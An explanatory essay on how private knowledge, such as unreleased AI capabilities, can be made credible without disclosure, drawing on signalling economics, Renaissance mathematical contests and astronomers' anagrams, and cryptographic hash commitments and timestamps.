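# How to Show Private Knowledge of AI Progress Without Disclosing It

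## What it takes to make a private claim believable

People who build advanced AI systems usually know more about them than outsiders do, and they do not publish everything they know. A company may have trained a model it has not released, or found a training method that competitors would copy. Its staff still discuss such things in interviews, policy papers and social media posts, and governments, investors and ordinary readers have to decide how much to believe. Inventors and mathematicians faced the same difficulty centuries before AI, and economists worked out much of the theory between 1962 and 1982.

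In an ordinary case, a researcher at an AI company writes online that an unreleased model has found serious errors in several well-known mathematical proofs. Readers ask for one example. The researcher declines because the model is confidential and an example would show competitors what to aim for. The post may be true, but it may also be an exaggeration, an honest mistake about what the model did, or an attempt to impress investors. Readers can't tell which from the post alone.

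A private claim is a statement whose evidence the speaker holds but does not publish. Private claims can also reach the public second-hand, as the November 2026 rumours about undisclosed cryptography findings did. In cryptographers' terms, the prover holds the secret and the verifier wants grounds to believe the claim. Leakage is whatever a demonstration reveals about the secret, including that it exists.

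### Six kinds of private claim

Private claims about AI differ in what they assert and in why the prover keeps the evidence back.

| Kind of claim | An example | A reason for withholding the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An ability | The model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. | A public display would hand the flaws to attackers. |
| A finding | A particular encryption method has a weakness. | The finding is itself the danger. |
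| A method | A new way of training halves the cost of a model. | Competitors would copy it. |
| A forecast | Models will do most of the company's research within two years. | The forecast rests on confidential results. |
| The safety of a system | The model cannot help an amateur to make a biological weapon. | The test questions contain dangerous material. |
| The company's own conduct | The company ran every test it had promised before it used the model. | The records contain trade secrets. |

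Different kinds of claim need different checks. One honest demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something at least once. Safety is harder to establish because a thousand harmless answers do not rule out a harmful one, so the verifier also needs to know how hard the testers looked and whether they were competent to find anything. Events will eventually show whether a forecast was right, though perhaps too late to be useful. A good result can show that some new method exists without showing which method it is. Claims about a company's conduct are hard to check because the company making them usually also keeps the records.

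A demonstration is anything the prover does to support a claim without publishing the evidence. It may show that the claim is true, that the prover holds the secret, that the prover held it by a certain date, or that the prover has an ability. People often confuse these, but a demonstration can show one without showing another. Someone who announces a theorem without a proof may turn out to be right by luck. A hash commitment, which is a short published string that fixes a hidden text, can show that the text existed by the day of publication, but not that the text is true. A company that produces a correct solution to a hard problem clearly has the solution, but its staff may have written it rather than its model. To establish the model's ability, the verifier would want to choose the problem, or at least know that nobody had already solved it, and would want some assurance about how much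 help the model had.

### A test of credibility

How far should a demonstration move a sceptical verifier? Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer in a convenient form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(demonstration | knows) / P(demonstration | does not know)

The prior odds are the verifier's odds, before the demonstration, that the prover has the claimed knowledge or ability, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the chance that a prover who knows would produce this demonstration, divided by the chance that a prover who does not know would produce it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) uses the same formula to build a theory of how buyers and investors interpret information.

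Suppose a verifier gives the researcher's claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. The researcher then passes a test that a prover with the knowledge would pass 80% of the time and a bluffer 4%. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds become 20 to 9 and the probability rises to about 69%. A second, independent test of the same strength would raise it to about 98%. A verifier who started at 1% would reach only about 17% after the first test. Two people can therefore watch the same demonstration, reason correctly, and still disagree about the claim.

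The strength of evidence for a private claim depends mostly on how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. A dull demonstration that a bluffer couldn't stage can therefore be stronger evidence than an impressive one that a bluffer could. Plain assertion is weak evidence because people who exaggerate or have misread their own results make assertions too. A signal that is equally likely whatever the truth is, which Milgrom calls neutral, doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

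The ratio also depends on how many attempts the verifier does not see. If a bluffer can take the 4% test ten times in private and publish only a success, they have about a 34% chance of getting at least one. A knowing prover with ten attempts is almost certain to get one, so the ratio falls from 20 to about 3, and the verifier who began at 10% should rise only to about 25%. Milgrom analyses a similar case, in which a salesman has N pieces of data about a product and the customer has time to take in only k of them. The salesman reports the k most favourable, so a rational customer assumes that each missing piece is no better than the worst one reported. This correction works only if the customer knows N, and outsiders seldom know how many problems a company gave its model before it announced a success.

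### Arrow's paradox and leakage

The simplest way to demonstrate a private claim is to hand over the evidence. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, by the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), explains why holders of valuable information avoid doing so. A buyer cannot know the information's value until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost." Any buyer can also reproduce the information at little or no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly.

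Arrow suggested that buyers would fall back on the average value of that class of information in past experience. In terms of the formula, they would use only the prior. The holder of an unusually good secret would then get the price, or the credence, of an average one, and so would the holder of a worthless secret.

Legal protection helps, since a patent holder can show an invention and keep the exclusive right to use it. Arrow doubted that such protection could ever be complete, because any productive use of information reveals at least part of it, and workers carry what they know from firm to firm. He gave the example of a metal that elaborate tests show to be resistant to high heat. A second inventor who hears of this and starts testing chemically related metals is already using the first inventor's discovery, though nobody has told him how to make or treat anything. Similarly, when an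 AI company shows what its model can do but keeps the method secret, competitors learn that the result is possible and roughly where to search, which may be a large part of the secret's value.

### Cheap talk

A prover who will not hand over evidence can still make a claim. Economists call messages cheap talk when they take no money or effort to send and nobody can check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows some quantity, such as how capable a model is, and a receiver who hears the message and then takes an action that affects them both. The sender would like the receiver to act as though the quantity were somewhat different from what it is. The paper shows that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender reports only a range in which the quantity falls. The ranges can be finer when the two sides'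 interests are closer.

A simple example shows why. Suppose the model's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants an accurate estimate, the sender wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high, and each loses the square of the distance between the receiver's estimate and the one they want. Exact reports cannot last, because if the receiver took them at face value, a sender who knew the answer was 0.5 would say 0.6, and the receiver would soon stop believing the numbers. But a choice of two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", can last. The receiver translates them into estimates of 0.15 and 0.65. A sender whose true figure is exactly 0.3 wants the receiver to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those estimates, and so has no reason to prefer either message. Senders with lower figures do better with the low message, and senders with higher figures do better with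 the high one. If the sender wants the estimate to be too high by 0.25 or more, even a coarse report like this carries no information.

An AI company can be biased toward high or low estimates of its models' abilities. High estimates help when it is raising money, and low ones may help when it is talking to a regulator about danger. A listener who knows the direction of the bias can still learn something from the company's claims, especially from those that go against it.

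People in laboratory experiments are somewhat more honest than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* confirmed that senders convey less as the two sides' preferences diverge, but it also found that their messages were consistently more informative than they would be if senders were purely selfish. An insider's word alone is therefore probably some evidence for a claim, though it is difficult to say how much, since the subjects were playing for laboratory stakes.

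### Costly signals

A claim becomes more credible when backing it up takes more money or effort for someone making it falsely than for someone making it truthfully. Spence (1973) worked this out in *Job Market Signaling* for employers who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another group is worth 2. Education doesn't raise anyone's output, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2, in money and effort combined.

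Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises any worker's wage by 1. Reaching it costs a less productive worker y*, so that worker stays below it if y* is more than 1. It costs a more productive worker y*/2, so that worker reaches it if y* is less than 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, the two groups therefore choose different levels of education, and the employers' belief that education marks more productive workers turns out to be correct.

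To be believable, a demonstration must cost more for a company that lacks the knowledge than for one that has it. Spence points out that if a signal costs everyone the same, everyone will invest in it equally and it won't distinguish anyone. A lavish launch event costs an AI company as much when its model is mediocre as when it is excellent, so the event is mainly evidence that the company has money. Solving a problem picked by an outsider is easy for a company whose model has the ability, and very expensive or impossible for one whose model lacks it. In the formula's terms, this difference in cost keeps P(demonstration | does not know) low.

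Signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's model, education thresholds of 1.1 and 1.9 sort workers equally well, but the higher one costs each productive worker 0.95 instead of 0.55 and gives employers no more information. Spence limited his argument to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for truthful signalling. Companies that make announcements every few months have such a reputation to lose, which gives their statements some credibility that an anonymous post lacks.

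### What silence means

Cheap talk is the extreme case in which a speaker loses nothing by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with a line of work that began in 1981, in which the speaker may withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify whatever the speaker says. Under that assumption, listeners can also learn something from the speaker's silence.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and the label, if there is one, must be true. A seller with seven apples will write "at least seven" rather than "at least six", because customers will pay more. Customers who see "at least six" can therefore conclude that the box holds exactly six, and those who see no label can conclude that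 it is empty. Knowing this, every seller discloses the full number. Economists call this process unravelling. The best sellers disclose to stand out, the next best then have to disclose to avoid being mistaken for worse ones, and so on down.

Milgrom proves that a rational buyer ends up knowing everything relevant that the salesman knows. No salesman will make a report that leaves the buyer's estimate of quality below what the full data would support, because he could always show the full data. So the buyer's estimate is never too low. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, and if they are never too low, that means they are never too high either.

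The argument depends on strong assumptions, so a company that declines to prove its model safe may still have a safe one. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of theory and evidence from markets such as healthcare and finance, lists eight of these assumptions. They include that disclosure is free, that sellers have complete information about their own product, and that buyers draw rational conclusions about sellers who say nothing. Several of the eight are doubtful for AI companies.

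Cost is the most obvious failure, and for the holder of a secret the cost is mainly leakage. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) set out the standard model, in which a manager who knows the firm's value u can keep quiet or disclose it truthfully at a cost c. Only managers whose value is above some threshold x disclose, and the threshold satisfies

x − c = E[u | u ≤ x]

The left side is what the firm at the threshold is worth after paying to disclose. The right side is the average value of the firms that stay silent, which is what investors will pay for a silent one. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average below x is x/2 and the threshold is 2c. When c is 0, every firm discloses, as in the apple example. When c is 0.2, firms worth less than 0.4 stay silent, and their average value is 0.2. Once c reaches 0.5, no firm discloses, so silence no longer suggests that a firm is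 worth less than average.

In the model, every firm has the same c, which is unrealistic for dangerous knowledge. The more serious a flaw in an encryption method is, the more harm publishing it does, so the people with the most important findings may have the strongest reasons to say nothing. Silence could then indicate an important finding, the opposite of what is usually inferred.

Audiences can also be too trusting when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran the disclosure game in a laboratory. As expected, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who withheld, at least until they had repeated feedback on their guesses. The public gets very little feedback of that kind about unreleased models.

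Unravelling also requires that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding information. Milgrom points out that in the model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders cannot verify this about an AI company, and they will infer nothing from its silence about an AI model they have never heard of.

Finally, a silent company may have no bad results to hide because it has not looked for any. Dranove and Jin report theoretical work finding that when sellers must pay to learn about their own products, a legal duty to disclose can lead them to learn less. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found. A developer with a duty to publish every alarming test result would have the same reason to run fewer tests, unless someone else could require it to run the tests as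 well as publish the results.

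## Anagrams, sealed letters and mathematical duels, 1535 to 1700

Mathematicians and astronomers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries often had reason to keep a discovery secret. A secret method could win a contest against a rival who lacked it, and there were no scientific journals until 1665. Some therefore proved their skill by solving problems other people set. Others wrote a discovery down in a form nobody else could read, and explained it later.

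### The contest over the cubic equation

Early in the sixteenth century Scipione dal Ferro, a lecturer at Bologna, found a rule for solving equations of the form x³ + px = q. He never published it, but his pupil Antonio Maria Fior learned it and challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher of arithmetic, to a contest. MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, a collection of translated letters and dialogues, gives the terms. Each man wrote thirty problems, sealed them and left them with a notary. They had forty or fifty days to solve each other's problems, and whoever solved more would take the honours and a small reward.

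All thirty of Fior's problems required dal Ferro's rule. Tartaglia discovered the rule himself on 12 February 1535, eight days before the deadline, as Katscher (2011) recounts in *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation*. He then solved all thirty problems in two hours, while Fior could not answer Tartaglia's questions. Much of this account rests on Tartaglia's own word, and an acquaintance, Zuanne da Coi, told him it was hard to believe he had solved the problems so quickly.

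Fior's third problem was to find a number that makes 5 when added to its cube, or x³ + x = 5. Checking an answer takes a minute, since the cube of 1.516 is about 3.484, and adding 1.516 gives 5.000. Finding an exact answer was much harder, and the friar Luca Pacioli had written in a well-known treatise that no general rule was possible. A challenge problem is a task like this one that is hard to solve and easier to check. AI companies now use such tasks to show what unreleased models can do.

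The approximate answer 1.516 is weak evidence that the solver has a rule, because patient trial and error would also produce it. In modern notation, the rule is

x = ∛(√((q/2)² + (p/3)³) + q/2) − ∛(√((q/2)² + (p/3)³) − q/2)

and for Fior's problem it gives

x = ∛(√(679/108) + 5/2) − ∛(√(679/108) − 5/2)

Nobody is likely to find that expression by trial, so it is far stronger evidence than the decimal, but it also reveals much of the rule. A good mathematician would notice that 5/2 is half the number in the problem, and could work out that 679/108 is the square of 5/2 plus the cube of 1/3. Tartaglia could safely show such answers to Fior, who already knew the rule, but not to others. In 1539 the Milanese physician and mathematician Girolamo Cardano asked for the contest problems with their solutions. Tartaglia refused because a single solved case would give the rule away, and let Cardano's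 messenger have only Fior's questions.

Anyone with the rule could solve all thirty of Fior's problems, so Tartaglia's later correct answers added little evidence to the first few. Tartaglia said he made his own thirty problems all different to show that his skill did not rest on one or two private discoveries. Fior's failure to solve them showed that he was a narrower mathematician than Tartaglia, but not that he lacked dal Ferro's rule.

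Fior's challenge probably helped Tartaglia find the secret rule. MacTutor's biography says that Tartaglia exerted himself once it was clear that every problem had the same form. Tartaglia's own wording suggests that he found the rule before he collected the sealed problems. But Fior had already been boasting that he alone could solve such equations, so a capable rival could infer that a rule existed, much as a second inventor could learn where to search from news of Arrow's heat-resistant metal.

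Cardano sent Tartaglia problems of his own, and Tartaglia accused him of passing on questions he could not answer himself. Cardano then sent two more questions by a messenger who carried the solutions separately. Tartaglia was to return his answers first, so that he could not read Cardano's and pretend to have known them. This tested Cardano as well as Tartaglia, provided that both men trusted the messenger.

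Tartaglia finally told Cardano the rule in March 1539, in a poem, after Cardano had sworn on the Gospel never to publish it. Cardano printed it in 1545, and Tartaglia published his own account a year later, according to Museo Galileo's *Niccolò Tartaglia*.

### Newton's anonymous answer

In 1696 the Swiss mathematician Johann Bernoulli challenged the mathematicians of Europe to find the path that takes a body moving under gravity from one point to a lower point, not directly beneath it, in the least time. This is called the brachistochrone problem, from the Greek for "shortest time". Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser report in the French magazine Pour la Science (2013) that Bernoulli already had a solution and is supposed to have issued the challenge to test his brother Jakob, with whom he was on bad terms.

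The path is a cycloid, the curve that a point on the rim of a rolling wheel traces. Isaac Newton received the problem in January 1697 and had an answer by the next day. The Royal Society's journal printed it without his name. Newton explained how to draw the right cycloid through A and B, but not how he had found the answer. Bernoulli could compare the answer with his own, and he famously recognised the author "as the lion by its claw".

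Newton's answer was good but not conclusive evidence that its author could solve such problems. The cycloid was one of the best-known curves of the century, so a bluffer might have guessed it. Showing this ability also revealed Newton's identity, mainly because Bernoulli knew of very few people in England who could have solved the problem.

### Galileo's anagram and Kepler's reading of it

A contest can show that somebody has a method, but it is little use to an astronomer who has seen something new and wants credit for seeing it first. In July 1610 Galileo turned his telescope on Saturn and saw what looked like three bodies in a row, almost touching. He sent several scholars this string of letters:

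smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras

In November he explained that the letters, rearranged, spelled *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, or "I have observed the highest planet triple". The highest planet was Saturn, the most distant then known.

Cryptographers would now call Galileo's string a commitment, which its author opens by revealing the statement. A good commitment is hiding, so that nobody can read it early, and binding, so that its author cannot open it to a different statement. Galileo's string hid its statement well. *The Study of Saturn's Rings, 1610-1675* (Van Helden, 1970) records that the English astronomer Thomas Harriot tried to solve it as a message about the Moon's shadow. Hiding alone doesn't establish priority, which also depends on binding. *Isaac Thuret* (2018), a history of a clockmaker's quarrel with the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens, leaves binding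 out when it repeats a common view that these anagrams established priority because nobody could decipher them without knowing the discovery.

The astronomer Johannes Kepler accidentally showed the difficulty when he rearranged the letters of Galileo's anagram into what he called a semi-barbaric verse, *Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, a greeting to the twin offspring of Mars. He took it to mean that Galileo had found two moons of Mars. The guess was attractive because Earth has one moon and Galileo had already found four at Jupiter, so two at Mars would fit between them. Kepler tells the story in the preface to *Dioptrice*, his 1611 book on lenses, which Søren Larsen translated in 2025.

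Kepler's verse and Galileo's sentence use exactly the same 37 letters, if u and v count as one letter, as they did in Latin. Galileo could therefore have waited to see what astronomers found and then presented the anagram as a statement about Mars. Mars does have two moons, which Asaph Hall discovered in 1877, but they were far too faint for Galileo's telescope. Kepler's reading would have given Galileo written "proof" of a discovery he could not have made.

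Galileo's version is still the more convincing, since it is good Latin and *umbistineum* is not a Latin word. But a reader can judge this only by taste. The 37 letters can be arranged in about 10³³ ways, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, an author needs only one convenient alternative. Longer anagrams are worse in this respect. Each extra letter multiplies the number of sentences someone might write, but the number of possible letter counts grows much more slowly, so more sentences share the same letters. A short anagram leaves its author fewer alternatives, but rivals can solve it more easily.

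Galileo's letter of 30 July 1610 is better evidence of his priority than the anagram, and if its date is correct, it is enough by itself. In it he described Saturn's three bodies in plain words to Belisario Vinta, an official of his Medici patrons, and asked for secrecy until he published. He explained that if somebody else announced the discovery, the Medici would know that he had seen it first.

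Saturn is not triple, and neither document showed that it was. The two companions vanished from view in 1612, to Galileo's surprise. Huygens later worked out that they were a ring, which is hard to see when its edge faces the Earth. He too first published his solution as an anagram, and he revealed its meaning in 1659.

### Buying time

Anagrams also let a discoverer claim credit before making sure of the facts. Galileo sent Kepler an anagram about Venus in December 1610 and revealed the solution on 1 January 1611, when he said that he no longer had the slightest doubt. The solution was that Venus imitates the shapes of the Moon, which showed that Venus goes round the Sun. To disguise this message, Galileo had arranged its letters into another Latin sentence, meaning "These immature things are now read by me in vain," with an o and a y left over. He also gave away a little in his covering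 letter, which promised a strong argument for Copernicus's arrangement of the planets.

Huygens did much the same after he discovered a moon of Saturn in March 1655. *Huygens and Titan, Saturn's moon* (2012), a page from the Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW), describes how he sent a few correspondents a line adapted from Ovid followed by a string of spare letters. He kept observing, and a year later he revealed that the letters could be rearranged into a statement that the moon circles Saturn in sixteen days and four hours. The exact period made his statement more impressive than a vague one, because other astronomers could check it and a bluffer was unlikely to get it right.

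If the supposed moon had turned out to be a star, Huygens could have left the anagram unexplained. This is the problem of selective reveal, in which someone seals many statements and opens only those that came true. A reader who sees one successful anagram needs to know how many others the author sent.

Robert Hooke printed a shorter anagram, "ceiiinosssttuv", in 1676 under a heading that described it as the true theory of elasticity. Two years later he gave the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), the law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. The fourteen letters have about 1.2 billion possible orders, and very few of those can be Latin phrases about springs, so Hooke could not easily have substituted a different solution later. But the heading revealed the subject to rivals, and anyone who already suspected the law could put it into Latin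 and compare the letters.

Newton used a variant in a letter he wrote for the German mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, also in 1676. He counted the letters of a sentence instead of scrambling them, so the string began "6accdae13eff", for six a's, two c's, one d, one æ, thirteen e's and two f's. He published the sentence in his *Principia* in 1687. The sentence states the two central problems of calculus: given an equation between changing quantities, find their rates of change, and the reverse.

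The anagram is reasonable evidence that Newton had formulated those problems by 1676 and claimed to be able to solve them. It contains no method, so even somebody who decoded it at once could not have learned calculus from it. When supporters of Newton and Leibniz later fought over who had invented calculus, the anagram could not show that Newton had a working method in 1676, let alone that Leibniz had taken it from him. Historians have to rely on Newton's other papers for that.

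### Sealed packets and their keepers

Depositing a whole document in a sealed packet avoids Kepler's problem, because the text is fixed. On 16 March 1697, the French mathematician Guillaume de l'Hospital gave the secretary of the Paris Academy of Sciences his sealed solution to Bernoulli's brachistochrone problem. He opened it and read it out on 13 April. Members who trusted the secretary could be sure that l'Hospital had written that solution by 16 March.

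Depositing a sealed solution provides little evidence that it is correct, as Johann Bernoulli's packet shows. His brother Jakob had responded to the brachistochrone challenge with a challenge to find the curve of a given length that encloses the greatest area. Johann sent the Academy a sealed solution on 1 February 1701, to be opened only after Jakob's had appeared. The packet allowed him to show that he had not copied his brother, but according to Pour la Science, his solution was wrong.

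The Academy began its formal series of sealed packets in 1735 and still accepts them. Under the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), staff write the date and a serial number on the packet, in a register and on the author's receipt. An author may deposit two packets a year, may ask the Academy to open one after two years, and may take one back unopened. The Academy may open any that remain after a hundred years. The register records withdrawals and lets later readers count an author's deposits, which makes selective reveal easier to detect. However, only honesty prevents authors from depositing extra packets under friends' names.

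The Academy received more than 16,000 packets between 1735 and 1983, and depositors asked it to open or return only a small fraction. Many of the packets made claims that were wrong. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, that did not exist. He presented fourteen notes on the subject to the Academy that year and the next, and before four of those notes he had deposited a sealed packet with a very similar title. Other researchers also sealed packets about N-rays. None of them asked to have one opened, since nobody wanted to dispute priority for a discovery that turned out to be false.

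A packet can also prove much more than an anagram, because it has room for the full argument. Wolfgang Doeblin, a German-born mathematician serving in the French army, sealed his notebooks on the mathematics of random motion in February 1940 and died a few months later. The Academy opened them in 2000 with his brother's permission. Mathematicians then read the work, judged it correct and recognised Doeblin as a pioneer of the field.

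A sealed packet is useful only if people trust its keeper. The author has to trust the Academy not to read the packet early or lose it, and sceptics have to trust that its staff have not backdated the packet or let the author replace the contents. An anagram needs no such trust if its author sends copies to enough independent people, since each of them can confirm the date and the letters. Huygens combined the two methods in 1669, when he deposited anagrams of fourteen propositions with the Royal Society in London and asked it to register them. The Society could confirm when the anagrams arrived and how many there were, but it could not stop Huygens from choosing among several readings of each.

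## Hash commitments and timestamps, 1981 to 2022

Anagrams did not bind their authors to one reading, and sealed packets required trust in whoever kept them. In the 1980s cryptographers began to remove both weaknesses with mathematical functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

### A coin toss by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981), Blum imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. Bob does not want to call heads and then have to take Alice's word for how the coin landed.

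Instead, Alice picks a whole number x, applies a function f that they have agreed on, and sends Bob the result, f(x). Bob cannot work back from f(x) to x, so he guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then sends him x. Bob computes f(x) to check that it matches what she sent before, and he wins if he guessed correctly.

Alice's first message is a commitment, which must hide x from Bob and bind Alice to it. In the version Blum worked out in detail, f(x) is the remainder when x squared is divided by n, a 160-digit product of two primes. Bob has to guess which of two kinds of number x is, and every result could equally have come from either kind, so even unlimited computing power would not help him. The binding is weaker, because Alice could cheat if she found the two primes. Blum assumed finding them would take more than five years on a thousand of the fastest computers of the day, and he barred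 disputes older than that.

No commitment of this kind can both hide the statement perfectly and bind its author perfectly. If only one statement fits the published string, someone with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every possibility. If several fit, an author with unlimited computing power could switch to another. At least one of the two guarantees therefore depends on a computation that nobody can finish in time.

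Alice might also hear Bob's guess, realise that she has lost and hang up. Blum proposed that a judge inspect the signed messages and make the reluctant party finish the protocol, but people who publish commitments to predictions online rarely have such a judge.

### Sealing a statement with a hash

For written statements, the usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma in the text changes the whole string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 digits and letters. To seal a statement, its author takes four steps:

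1. Write the statement m, precisely enough for others to judge it later.
2. Draw a string of random characters r, called the salt, and keep it secret.
3. Publish H(m‖r), the hash of the statement followed by the salt.
4. When the time comes, publish m and r, so that anyone can compute the hash again and compare.

In *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?*, a 2022 discussion on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, a participant gave much the same recipe for predictions about AI progress. The person who asked the question wanted a safe way to register ideas for building artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks. Many members said they had such ideas but thought them too dangerous to publish. Sealing the ideas would let them show later that they had been right.

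The salt is essential because people can guess short statements. Suppose a rival suspects that a sealed sentence names one of 10 companies, one of 10 abilities, one of 100 dates and one of 100 test scores. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try all one million combinations and find the match in a millisecond. The same participant illustrated the danger with the hash of the word "cats", since there are only 456,976 strings of four letters.

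With a 128-bit salt, each of those million sentences has 2¹²⁸ possible versions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Checking every version of one sentence would take the same computer about 10²² years. The author must keep the salt secret until the reveal and must not lose it, because nobody can check the statement without it. Participants in the 2022 discussion suggested writing the text and salt on paper or keeping them in a password manager. The copy must be exact, because even the invisible line break that some programs add to the end of a text changes the hash.

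A careless format can weaken the binding too. Suppose a statement ends "the number of problems solved will be 1" and the salt begins with 0. The author could later claim that the statement ended in "10" and the salt was one character shorter, and the hash would still match. Fixing the salt's length in advance or putting a separator between the two parts prevents this. Another participant recommended HMAC, a standard way of combining a message with a secret key, which is safe even for a single-letter message such as "Y".

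### Proving the date

A hash can help establish priority only if other people can confirm when it appeared. On 28 January 2011, the pseudonymous LessWrong user Quirinus_Quirrell posted *A sealed prediction*, which contained the hash of a prediction on a subject he would not name. Readers promptly copied the hash into their own comments so that he could not edit it. Someone then asked how anyone could know that these readers were not all Quirrell under other names.

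*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) had already dealt with this problem more formally. In the simplest arrangement, a timestamping service receives the hash, adds the date and signs the result. The service never sees the document, so it cannot leak it. But a dishonest service could still collude with a client and sign a false date.

"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" (1991) proposed linking a time-stamping service's certificates together. Each certificate includes details of the previous request, plus a hash of that request's own links to earlier ones. The service cannot insert a document into last month's sequence, because other customers already hold the certificates that should refer to it. Nor can it issue a certificate dated next month, because it would need details of requests that have not arrived. A sceptic can ask the next customer in the sequence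 for their certificate, then the customer after that, for as long as the sceptic likes. The only way left to cheat is to fabricate a chain longer than the most suspicious sceptic would check.

They also proposed a scheme without a central service, in which the document's hash would select k other users at random as witnesses to sign and date it. If a fraction ε of users is corrupt, a forger must try about (1/ε)ᵏ hashes before one selects only corrupt witnesses. With a tenth of users corrupt and 20 witnesses, that is 10²⁰ attempts, or about 3,000 years at a billion a second. If nine-tenths were corrupt, 438 witnesses would give roughly the same protection.

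*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes a way to timestamp many documents with a much smaller public record. The method hashes the documents' hashes together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one string remains. Publishing that string makes it possible to prove that each document existed by then. With a million documents, each author needs to keep only 20 other hashes to prove that a document was among them. The paper suggested printing the final string in a newspaper, because libraries in many places keep copies. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and printed its hashes in the *New York Times*, according to *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020).

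Customers still had to trust Surety not to turn requests away, and the newspaper to show all its readers the same string. Bitcoin replaced both Surety and the newspaper with a chain of hashes that many competing computers extend and store. A forger who wanted to backdate an entry would have to redo the computing work done on the chain since the false date. One participant in the 2022 discussion proposed putting the hash in the message field of a small Bitcoin payment between two of one's own wallets.

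All these methods show that a document existed by a certain date, although it may be much older. Bayer and colleagues point out that an author who wants to show it is no older must include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's news. Someone who claims to have foreseen an event, or to have found something first, only needs to show that the document existed by a certain date.

### Twelve winners of one election

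On 30 November 2007, the cryptographers Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (2007) that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner. They published a hash of their prediction and said they would keep the name secret to avoid influencing voters. On the same web page, they admitted that they had prepared twelve PDF documents, each naming a different winner, all with the same hash. They displayed ten and kept two back so that they could still produce a correct "prediction" after the election.

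The trick worked because Stevens and colleagues had chosen MD5, a hash function then still in wide use. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues had found collisions in MD5, or pairs of different texts with the same hash. Many practitioners were not very worried, because the colliding texts were meaningless strings. By 2007, however, Stevens and colleagues could take two documents of their choosing and make the hashes equal by adding a block of random-looking characters to each. They hid these blocks in an invisible image inside each PDF.

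The team went from two documents to twelve using a method that John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno had described in 2005 and named the Nostradamus attack. Documents are made to collide in pairs, then those pairs with other pairs, and so on, as in a knockout tournament. Twelve documents need eleven collisions, each of which took less than two days on the PlayStation and an ordinary computer. The team first made eight documents, then added four more candidates as a precaution when the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize was announced.

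MD5 no longer bound its user to a single text, but it still hid the text. Nobody could read the two missing names from the hash, and a reader who examined one of the ten published files would find no sign of the other names. Such a cheat also has to prepare every version before publishing the hash. Someone who sealed a single text with MD5 could not later write a second one to fit, because matching an existing hash is much harder than making two new texts collide.

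Even a hash function with no design flaws is insecure if its output is too short. Finding a collision in an n-bit hash takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts, because each new text can collide with any earlier one. For MD5's 128-bit output, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ attempts, which a thousand computers each computing a billion hashes a second would finish in about seven months. SHA-256 would require about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible.

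The format of the statement also matters. Quirrell pointed out in 2011 that a collision is useful only if both texts look innocent, and that nobody publicly knew how to do this for two plain sentences, even with MD5. A cheat could hide random-looking characters in many places in a PDF, or in an overlong salt, but would have much less room in a short sentence with a short salt. Quirrell used SHA-1, and a team that included Stevens published the first SHA-1 collision in 2017. But he had also posted hashes of the same text from three other functions, including SHA-512, and a false text would have to match them all.

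Authors can protect an old timestamp by renewing it with a better hash function before the old function fails. Haber and Stornetta first suggested stamping the old certificate again. In a paper with Bayer, they corrected this and said the author has to stamp the document and the certificate together. The certificate contains only the old hash, so someone who later found a collision could attach a different document to it.

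### Selective reveal

A sound hash function does not prevent selective reveal, in which an author seals many forecasts and opens only those that came true. Suppose someone seals 20 independent forecasts, each with a 10% chance of coming true. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the author will have at least one success to show 88% of the time. The chance of at least two is 61%. Readers who suspect an author of doing this should give one success little weight.

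Someone who wants to cheat can seal every possible set of answers, one of which is certain to be entirely correct. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets, and a computer can seal them all in far less than a second.

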